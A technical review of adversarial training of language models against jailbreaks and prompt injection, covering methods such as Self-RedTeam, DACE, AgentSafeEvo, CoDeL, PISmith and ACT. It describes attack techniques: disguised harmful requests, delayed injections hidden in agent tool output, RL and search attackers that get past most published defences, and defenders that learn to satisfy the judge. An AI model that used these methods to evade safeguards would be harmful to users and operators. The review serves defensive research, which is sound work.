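The attacker starts with A, and the defender patches A, which cuts the success rate from 80% to 10%. The attacker switches to B, and the success rate returns to 80%. The defender moves its patch to B, which leaves A open again, so the attacker returns to A. The developer sees a large improvement after every round of training, yet an attacker who can choose freely between A and B will succeed against the finished defender 80% of the time.

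The defender does better by choosing at random which attack to patch. If it patches A with probability p, attack A succeeds with probability 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p), and attack B with probability 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). When p is 0.5, both attacks succeed 45% of the time. At any other value, one attack works more often, and the attacker would pick that one. An attacker who uses A and B equally often also succeeds 45% of the time, whichever attack the defender patches. When both sides split evenly, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. A chat model with partial resistance to both attacks would achieve much the same result as a defender that patches at random.

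Joint training doesn't automatically reach this mix. If both sides adjust in small steps, the defender shifts towards patching A while A is the more common attack, the attacker then shifts towards B, and the two can circle the even mix without settling on it. Circling is less likely if each side responds to the other's past behaviour as well as its latest, for example if the defender also trains on old attacks.

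The cycle also depends on the defender being able to hold only one patch. A model that could hold both would bring the success rate down to 10%. The attacker would then need a third attack, and Dunn and colleagues' image generator was still producing new attacks after 30 rounds.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single chat model attack itself. Learning by playing against oneself in this way is called self-play, and they named the method Self-RedTeam. It works as follows:

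1. The program gives the model a seed request and tells it to act as the attacker. Some seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. Others only sound similar, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
2. The model reasons in private and then rewrites the seed. It should disguise a harmful request without losing its aim, or make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless.
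3. The same model, now acting as the defender, sees only the rewritten request. It reasons in private and replies.
4. WildGuard, a classifier that serves as the judge, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. The program scores both roles and updates the model's single set of weights.

The harmless seeds keep the defender from winning by refusing everything. Half of all seeds skip the attacker and go to the defender unchanged, so the defender also trains on plain requests.

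Two terms make up the contest. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite score on both terms. If each term is worth one point, the totals are:

| Request, according to the judge | Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker |
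|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful help | 0 | 0 |

Both roles also gain points for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public text, and lose points if they don't. The attacker gains further points for faithfulness if the judge puts its rewrite in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses points otherwise. This stops the attacker from turning every seed into the same kind of request. It also penalises an attack so well disguised that the judge classes it as harmless.

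Because the same weights learn both roles, the program compares each text only with texts from the same role. Suppose that, with these extra points included, four attacks score 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the replies to them score 3, 3, 3 and 1. The average of all eight scores is 1.5, so if the roles were pooled, the one good attack would be only 0.5 above average and the other three 1.5 below, mostly because the defender is winning. Compared only with other attacks, the good one is 1.5 above average and the others are 0.5 below. The program then divides each difference by the spread of scores within that role. Liu and colleagues found this separate normalisation critical for learning two opposed roles in one model.

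Playing the game made the model safer but worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The full method therefore also trains the model on 30,000 ordinary exchanges whose answers the original model wrote. This raised the win rate to 38.1% but made the model less safe. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, succeeded 37.2% of the time against the full version and 27.2% of the time against the version trained without the extra exchanges.

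### What the safety theorem promises

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified game, the defender replies safely to every prompt. In this game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 or more for a safe one, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

At equilibrium, no prompt draws an unsafe reply. If one did, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to −1, the worst possible score. The attacker is already doing as well as it can at equilibrium, so the defender would already be scoring −1. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by changing only its own strategy and refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

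The two-patch game also has an equilibrium, but attacks succeed 45% of the time there because the defender has no option that is always safe. If it could refuse everything without penalty, attacks would never succeed at equilibrium. The proof therefore holds only if refusals score at least zero on every prompt, including harmless ones. In the actual reward, this requires the refusal term to be no larger than the harm term. If the two are equal, harmful help on a request the judge labels harmless also scores 0, so a score of 0 no longer guarantees a safe reply. The proof therefore applies to the contest terms only when the refusal term is smaller than the harm term. Even then, a model that refuses every request satisfies the theorem's conclusion.

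Because of the format and faithfulness terms, the two sides' scores are no longer exact opposites. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as rules about which strategies each side may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers that follow the rules.

They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Training stopped after 200 steps, and WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded between 21% and 54% of the time, so the trained models were well short of the equilibrium the theorem describes. In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model overlooks a kind of harm, training doesn't reward the attacker for eliciting it or penalize the defender for providing it.

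### How much safer self-play made the models

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. They used 14 safety tests: 11 fixed sets of prompts and three programs that attack the model directly. The table shows results before and after Self-RedTeam. XSTest again measures over-refusal.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
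|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 87.2% → 89.0% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 95.6% → 96.3% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 92.4% → 94.9% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 98.8% → 92.0% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

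The headline figure is a fall in attack success of up to 95%. Llama 3.1 8B shows a fall of that size on plain harmful requests, but its rate was already low, dropping from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the four models with ordinary safety training improved by 38% to 68%. Their training seeds also came from WildJailbreak.

Over-refusal stayed low on XSTest, and three of the five models kept or slightly improved their AlpacaEval scores. Over-refusal was a larger problem on WildJailbreak's harder harmless requests, which were deliberately worded to look like attacks. The Llama model without safety training answered 99.2% of these before Self-RedTeam and 80.6% afterwards.

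The gains were uneven against attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell by about half, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

To test how much the adapting attacker helped, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B as a defender only, on a fixed set of prompts and the same ordinary exchanges. Self-RedTeam improved safety by a further 17.33% on average. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against the Self-RedTeam model and 50.5% against the defender-only model. The two models answered nearly the same share of XSTest requests (96.3% and 96.9%). The defender-only model had no attacker writing new prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an attacker that adapts from the benefit of having any attacker.

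The effect on the attacker is clearer. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic, and many were variations on a disinformation campaign regardless of the seed. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Even so, the attacks were only as varied as an even mix of 4.6 of the scheme's 35 tactics, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender.

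Private reasoning seemed to matter most for Llama. A version without it answered 52.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 93.6% for the full method. The full method also included the ordinary exchanges, which may account for part of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which shifts a model's internal activations. Latent training removed nearly all harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest requests, compared with about 95% after Self-RedTeam. A similar model trained with latent shifts in the MixAT experiments answered 63.6%, so the latent training may have been too strong in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

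Self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, because the model had to write the attacks. When training included the ordinary exchanges, both methods took about three and a half hours for Llama on four GPUs.

### Separate models with different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one set of weights for both attacker and defender. In their view, a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Training for one role may also affect the other, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse to write attacks. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models at the same time.

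AdvGame also rejects a zero-sum reward, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Under that reward, an attacker wins by making the defender produce gibberish, because the defender has failed, but gibberish is of no use to a real attacker. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. Deflecting means giving safe information on a related subject instead of the help the user asked for. The defender is rewarded for the opposite behavior in each case.

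AdvGame's judge compares outputs instead of scoring them one at a time, because language models are better at saying which of two replies is preferable than at giving consistent marks. For each seed, the attacker writes two versions, and the defender replies twice to each. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two versions by looking at those replies. A version that changes the meaning of the seed always loses to one that keeps it. Both models then learn from a loss of the form

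$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where y_w is the preferred text, y_l the other one, π the model in training and π₀ the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the other, and β is 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. *DuoGuard* (2025) also uses a loss of this kind, according to Liu and colleagues, but in repeated rounds and with a safety classifier as the defender.

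This loss works even when a slightly different version of the model wrote the texts. AdvGame therefore uses a running average of each model's recent weights to generate the attacks and replies, which made training more stable. In the two-patch game, such averaging would reduce the swings between A and B.

Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame kept or improved the usefulness of Qwen2.5-7B while making attacks noticeably less successful. They also report that the defender resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. AdvGame guards against over-refusal by having its judge prefer the more compliant reply to a harmless seed.

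*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models, but returns to training them in turns. The defender trains for a number of steps while the attacker is frozen, and then they switch. Ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker on examples that cover 20 rewriting strategies and include the reasoning behind each rewrite. The rewards for harm and refusal are like those in Self-RedTeam. Only the attacker has to reason in a set format, because requiring this of the defender made it less capable.

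MAGIC has its own safety theorem, based on a stricter kind of equilibrium than Nash equilibrium. Wen and colleagues require the defender to give its best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If any of its replies to a prompt were unsafe, the defender could score higher by refusing in those cases, so all its replies must be safe. At an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the defender could still reply unsafely one time in ten to a prompt the attacker never sends, provided that the other nine replies score well enough to keep the attacker from switching to that prompt.

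The theorem's conclusion is stronger because its assumption is stronger. Training improves the defender on the prompts that the attacker sends, but the theorem doesn't show that the defender will reply as well to all other prompts.

### Attackers that narrow and defenders that forget

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which joint training goes wrong. Attack strategy collapse is another name for mode collapse, and it leaves the defender with only a few kinds of attack to learn from. In adversarial forgetting, the defender loses its resistance to earlier attacks as the attacker switches to new ones, much as the defender in the two-patch game gives up its patch on A to stop B. The two can reinforce each other, because once the defender forgets an old attack, training rewards the attacker for returning to it.

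To measure collapse, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, made up of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role play, slang and hypothetical questions. If p is the share of attacks in each cell, the attacker has collapsed when

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120} < \tau$$

Here H is the entropy, which is highest when the attacks are spread evenly, and τ is a chosen threshold. An attacker that uses all cells equally scores 1, and one that divides its attacks equally among three cells scores 0.23.

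Forgetting is the average rise in success of old attacks, between the time t₀ when they first worked and a later time t:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

The definition is lenient because the average covers only attacks that succeeded at t₀. Suppose an attack worked 60% of the time at first, 5% after the defender had trained on it, and 50% a few rounds later. The defender has forgotten most of what it learned, but F is −10 points. Comparing the later rate with the lowest rate so far would catch such cases.

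DACE builds on MAGIC and adds a remedy for each problem. The attacker earns a bonus for using rarely used cells. The bonus is the rise in entropy from a new attack divided by the largest rise possible from any cell, with negative values counted as zero. For example, if three cells hold 6, 3 and 1 past attacks, a new attack earns the full bonus of 1 in the emptiest cell, 0.19 in the middle one and nothing in the fullest. Failed attacks earn half the bonus. Rewording a trick earns nothing extra if it stays in the same cell. Training one attacker against many defenders, as in GPT-Red, is another way to discourage reliance on a single trick.

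The attacker has to label each attack with the cell it uses, so it could in principle repeat one trick under different labels. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by first fine-tuning the attacker on examples whose labels match the text, and they also checked the labels afterwards.

For the defender, DACE keeps a pool of attacks that have worked. In each training step the defender faces 64 new attacks and 32 old ones. The program estimates how dangerous each old attack still is from s, the number of times it has worked, and f, the number of times it has failed:

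$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack with one success and no failures gets an estimate of 0.67, and one with ten successes and five failures gets 0.65, but the first estimate is much less certain. The program therefore draws a random value for each attack from a distribution around its estimate, which is wider when there are fewer results. It replays the attacks with the highest values, so it can choose uncertain attacks as well as proven ones. Before each round, it multiplies all the counts by 0.9 because results against an earlier defender become less relevant.

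The program drops an attack once it has more than two recorded results and its estimated success rate is below 0.45. A new attack starts with one success, so two failed replays lower its estimate to 0.4 and can remove it. This keeps the pool focused on current weaknesses, but replaying the pool can't detect forgetting that begins after an attack is dropped.

The table compares DACE with MAGIC and Self-RedTeam. Yu and colleagues copied the figures for those two methods from the MAGIC paper.

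| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 70.1% | 36.3% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 23.7% | 90.4% | 34.3% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 2.4% | 94.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 58.3% | 17.1% | 93.6% | 38.1% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.2% | 8.3% | 92.4% | 42.5% |
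| MAGIC | 7.6% | 1.3% | 88.8% | 31.0% |
| DACE | 7.5% | 1.9% | 92.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 65.9% | 21.3% | 90.8% | 24.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 21.4% | 14.4% | 94.9% | 21.4% |
| MAGIC | 14.7% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 24.1% |
| DACE | 11.8% | 0.8% | 89.4% | 23.1% |

MAGIC and DACE did much better than Self-RedTeam on these attacks, with little sign of extra refusals. DACE's lead over MAGIC was large for the smaller Qwen model and small for the other two. On Qwen2.5-14B, DACE's main advantage was that the model remained more useful.

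The choice of judge makes the comparison less reliable. MAGIC and DACE were trained with Qwen3Guard, the same classifier that scored the attacks in the table, while Self-RedTeam's standard version was trained with WildGuard. The Self-RedTeam results for Llama are also identical to those in Liu and colleagues' paper, even though that paper mostly used WildGuard as the judge and the two papers report different figures for the original model. A different judge may therefore have scored that row, in which case it may not be comparable with the others.

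With Qwen3Guard as the judge, DACE reduced the success rate of plain HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B from 25.0% to 0.9%. In a separate test of such requests with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 12.2%. The two judges' rates were nearly equal before training, so the large gap afterwards suggests that the defender had partly learned to produce replies that Qwen3Guard accepts.

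Attacks still succeeded least often against DACE under GPT-4o. PAIR succeeded 17.8% of the time against DACE's Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25.3% for MAGIC's, 31.9% for Self-RedTeam's and 44.4% for the original model. X-Teaming remained effective, succeeding on 79.1% of the harmful tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 94.9% before training.

The attackers differed more than the defenders. After 300 steps, DACE's attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on average against four models it had never trained against. The success rate of MAGIC's attacker fell from 43.9% halfway through training to 14.3%, well below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. Late in training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the grid and MAGIC's used 46%. However, the two had almost the same entropy, which Yu and colleagues use in their own definition of collapse, at 0.72 and 0.71 of the maximum. DACE's attacker tried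 many more kinds of attack but still relied heavily on a few.

Removing one remedy at a time shows that the bonus makes the attacker use more of the grid, while the pool helps the defender keep resisting old attacks. Without the bonus, the attacker used only 34.7% of the grid, but the defender still resisted most old attacks. When the pool was removed instead, the attacker used 99.1% of the grid, but attacks from early in training succeeded 3.4 times as often as they did against the full system.

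Yu and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other. Attackers succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against the defender from the same round, and attackers from earlier rounds than the defender succeeded at most 1.88% of the time. There was no sign of the two-patch game's cycle. These rates could reflect a strong defender or a weak attacker, but a strong defender is more likely because the attacker succeeded against unfamiliar models.

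### Agents that use tools

An AI agent reads tool descriptions, web pages and files as well as the user's request, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets its attacker write an entire task: the user's request, the tools available and what those tools return. The defender attempts each task several times. For each attempt, a judge gives the defender one point for staying safe and one for completing the legitimate part of the task, and subtracts a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

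Wang and colleagues separated the two effects that Self-RedTeam's comparison had mixed. They used Qwen3-8B as the defender against two versions of the attacker. One kept writing new tasks but its weights stayed fixed, while the other learned from the defender's results.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench attacks that succeed | MCP Security Bench attacks that succeed | ALFWorld accuracy | ToolHop accuracy |
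|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| Updated attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 40.1% |
| Updated attacker, weighted tasks | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

Updating the attacker lowered attack success by a further 8.1 and 5.8 percentage points without making the agent worse at planning (ALFWorld) or at combining several tools to answer a question (ToolHop). The fixed attacker had already produced more than half of the total reduction, so much of the benefit came from training on generated tasks. The further reduction is the clearest evidence in these studies that an attacker that keeps learning makes better training data than a fixed one, though it comes from one small model.

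The last row adds a weight for each task. If the defender fails every attempt at a task, the attacker gets the maximum score, but the defender learns nothing because its own scores are all equal. The program therefore gives more weight to tasks with mixed results. For example, if two tasks come from the same seed, the one with identical scores on every attempt might get a weight of 0.5 and the one with varied scores a weight of 1.5. Applying the weights only to the attacker's updates produced the safest agent, with attacks succeeding 14.1% of the time on Agent-SafetyBench, but its ALFWorld accuracy fell to 29.1%.

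The closest proxy for over-refusal in the main results is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes while under attack. On AgentDojo, this share rose from 53.6% without training to 61.4% with the fixed attacker and 66.5% with the full method. Attack success fell from 22.2% to 6.7% and 6.2%, respectively, so updating the attacker hardly affected safety on this test.

The full method's final attacker still succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender, compared with 92.6% against the original model. Unlike DACE's attacker, it kept finding weaknesses in the defender it trained with, so the low rates on fixed benchmarks are weak evidence of how the agent would fare against an attacker that adapts.

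Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, trained their defender jointly with an attacker that doesn't use reinforcement learning, to address prompt injections that take effect slowly. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the malicious instruction looked like part of the normal work and the agent went astray only several steps later, but kept the attacker's goal and the place where the text was inserted the same. The attacks' success rate against TSGuard, an existing defence, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%.

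CoDeL's attacker looks for such delayed attacks with a tree search. The first level of the tree is the step at which the agent reads the injected text, the second is the method, and the third is the exact wording. A language model proposes new methods and wordings. To choose the next branch to explore, the program scores each one by

$$\frac{N_{\text{succ}}}{N}\,\Lambda + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

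where N is the number of attacks tried in the branch, N_succ the number that worked, and N_parent the number tried in the branch above. Λ is the average delay before the agent went astray, as a share of the length of the task. A branch with 6 successes in 10 and an average delay of 0.5 gets 0.30 from the first part of the formula. One with 4 successes in 10 and a delay of 0.9 gets 0.36, so the search prefers it. The second part, with its weight C, favours branches that the program has seldom tried.

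After each search, the defender trains with reinforcement learning on the attacks that worked, mixed with ordinary tasks. At each step it gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an injection and loses 8 for carrying it out. It gains 1.2 for making progress on the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. Refusing the injection and continuing with the task therefore scores 3.2, while refusing and abandoning the task scores −0.5.

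Yang and colleagues report that attack success fell from 36.4% to 4.2% across three benchmarks. The agent completed 83.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 60.2% for the best competing defence. It completed 77.9% with no attack, so it hadn't simply learned to stop whenever it was unsure. The higher rate under attack suggests that the two figures cover different mixes of tasks.

Tree search avoids one cause of mode collapse, because the attacker has no weights that could narrow to a single trick and the tree records everything it has tried. But that record includes results against earlier defenders, so the search keeps favouring a branch that used to work until enough new failures lower its score. The experiment compared CoDeL with filters, runtime checks and training on other sets of injections, so its lead doesn't show whether tree search produces better training attacks than a model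 trained with reinforcement learning would.

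## 2025–2026: trained defences meet new attackers

Many of the low attack success rates in studies of joint training come from tests against fixed sets of attacks, which researchers collected before the defence existed. A real attacker can experiment on the finished defence and keep whatever works.

Suppose 200 kinds of attack work on an undefended model, and a test set contains 20 of them. A developer trains the model to resist 190 kinds, including all 20 in the test, so the measured attack success rate is 0%. Someone who picks one of the 200 kinds at random succeeds 5% of the time. Someone who tries one kind after another needs about 18 tries on average to find one that works, and can then use it every time. The attack success rate against the same defence is 0%, 5% or nearly 100%, depending on the attacker.

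Reinforcement learning automates this search. Only the ten remaining kinds earn a reward, so training makes the attacker use them more and more, and the developer's work on the other 190 no longer helps.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They had four kinds of attacker:

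- A gradient attack, GCG, which they used against only one defence.
- A language model trained with reinforcement learning. It made five attempts per session, seeing the defended system's reply and a score after each one.
- A genetic search, in which a language model proposed new versions of the best attacks so far.
- More than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the results of the automated attacks and, for four of the defences, the results of earlier or weaker attacks.

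| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Weaker attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | RL; gradient | – | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tunes the model on attacks | RL | – | 100% |
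| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model on attacks | RL | – | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Fine-tunes the model on attacks | Search | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Search | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Search | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a secret test task | RL | Near zero | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | – | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

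Three of the defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, train the defending model itself on attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that these three failed because their training attacks were weak or prepared in advance. They note that in work on images, only training that optimises new attacks as the model changes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

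Adversarial training played a larger part in the twelve defences than this grouping suggests. Three of the filters, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, also learned from known attacks. Data Sentinel even trained its detector with a min-max objective to prepare it for attackers that adapt. The RL attacker still got past it in every case, so a min-max objective does not guarantee robustness if the training attacks are too weak or too narrow.

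The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tasks and attackers differed. PIGuard's 71% may also depend as much on the search as on the filter. On a selection of defences and tasks that both people and the search attacked, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while people collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers gave their attackers large amounts of computation to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

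### PISmith

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) modifies an RL attacker for prompt injection so that it can learn even when a strong defence blocks almost every attempt. It adds a bonus for variety when the attacker's outputs become too predictable, and this bonus is largest when few attempts succeed. It also gives rare successes more weight in training. If 1 attempt in 15 works, that success counts about 4.5 times as much as usual, and the extra weight disappears once half of the attempts work.

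Against Meta-SecAlign, an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) succeeded on 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 sets of tasks. Adding only the extra weight on successes raised the rate to 9%, adding only the variety bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. The attacker with both changes almost always succeeded within ten attempts. A developer who had tested Meta-SecAlign only with the ordinary RL attacker could have called the test adaptive and reported a 5% success rate.

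The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on only 100 examples from one set of questions. Yin and colleagues also tested seven defences added to an undefended chat model, Qwen3-4B. The fixed attack in the table combines several standard tricks, and accuracy is the model's score on the tasks when not under attack.

| Defence | Accuracy | Fixed attack succeeds | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
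|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 74% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| Instructional (a warning in the prompt) | 73% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

PIGuard and PromptGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate by about 60 percentage points, but they reduced PISmith's single-attempt success rate by only 10 and 3 points, respectively. DataFilter and DataSentinel were more effective against PISmith, partly because they also blocked harmless text, and accuracy fell when they were used.

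Even PISmith's success rates depend on the range of tasks the attacker has trained on. On AgentDojo, an attacker trained on one group of office tasks succeeded in 24% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. After also training on tasks from AgentDyn, it succeeded in 52% of single attempts against the same model.

### Activation consistency training

Some defenders have since tested their methods against attackers of this kind. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, worked with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their method, ACT, trains on pairs of prompts: a clean prompt x and an attacked version x′. For prompt injection, x is the same task without the injected instruction. For jailbreaks, x is the plain harmful request and x′ is a disguised one. The loss is

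$$\sum_{\ell,\,t}\big\lVert h_\theta(x')_{\ell,t}-h_0(x)_{\ell,t}\big\rVert^2$$

where h_θ gives the activations of the model in training, h₀ those of the original model, ℓ is the layer and t the token. The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, usually about six formatting tokens just before the reply. By then the model has read the whole prompt, so if these activations match, the reply should start as though the attack were absent. Latent adversarial training shifts activations to create attacks, whereas ACT uses attacks written in text and corrects the activations they produce.

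The defended models were trained on a small, fixed set of attacks, either 500 simple injections or about 100 jailbreaks made with PAIR. For the test, Shah and colleagues trained a new RL attacker against each version of each model. An injection attack counted as successful if at least one of 8 attempts worked, and a jailbreak if at least one of 40 did. The last column gives MMLU accuracy for the original model, then for the versions trained against injections and jailbreaks.

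| Model | Injections that succeed: original → ACT | Jailbreaks that succeed: original → ACT | MMLU: original / injection / jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% → 63.0% | 100% → 14% | 60.9% / 58.9% / 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% → 59.3% | 100% → 0% | 80.3% / 76.8% / 75.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% → 49.5% | 97% → 0% | 75.9% / 73.3% / 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% → 37.0% | 94% → 1% | 83.1% / 74.9% / 75.2% |
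| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% → 96.3% | 88% → 33% | 69.6% / 67.8% / 66.9% |

ACT did much better against jailbreaks than against injections. On Qwen3-8B, fixed injections succeeded less than 3% of the time after training, but the RL attacker succeeded on 59.3% of examples. On Gemma, the RL attacker's success rate is 96.3% in one of the paper's tables and 100% in another, so training gave Gemma almost no protection against an attacker that adapts.

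The jailbreak results are impressive for so little training data, but each jailbreak attacker made only about 1,800 attempts during training, on 15 harmful requests, compared with about 19,200 for each injection attacker. The injection results also suggest that the RL attacker was weak. Against GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded on only 37.0% of examples with eight attempts at each, while fixed attacks worked 39.3% of the time on average with a single attempt. A better attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

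Another experiment suggests that ACT affects the decision to refuse before the model starts reasoning. The researchers replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the original model that favoured helping. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks.

### Training on stronger injections

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Meta-SecAlign, which trains on simple injections made from a template, by replacing these with injections from PAIR, a search method. For each training example, PAIR makes 240 attempts against the current version of the model, and the model trains on the most successful one. They chose search because training an RL attacker alongside the model would have taken too much computation. They also tried shifting the input embeddings, which is faster, but did not find it effective against prompt injection.

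Their second change is to the loss. Like AdvGame's, it compares a preferred answer y_w with a worse one y_l, here an answer that follows the injection:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The two losses differ in their denominators. Meta-SecAlign uses the original model's probabilities for the attacked text x′, which keeps the new model close to one that follows injected instructions. SecPO instead uses the original model's probabilities for the clean text x, which reflect its behaviour without an attack.

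This also gives more weight to effective attacks. With the old loss, every example starts with a weight of 0.5. With SecPO and a β of 0.1, an example whose injection lowers the log-odds of y_w over y_l by 20 starts with a weight of 0.88, while one whose injection has no effect still starts at 0.5.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way, which took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. They then reused the finished injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately. The TAP attack searches a tree of rewrites. The PISmith attackers were trained afresh against each model.

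| Model and attack | Original | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger injections, old loss | Stronger injections, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP, 800 attempts | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
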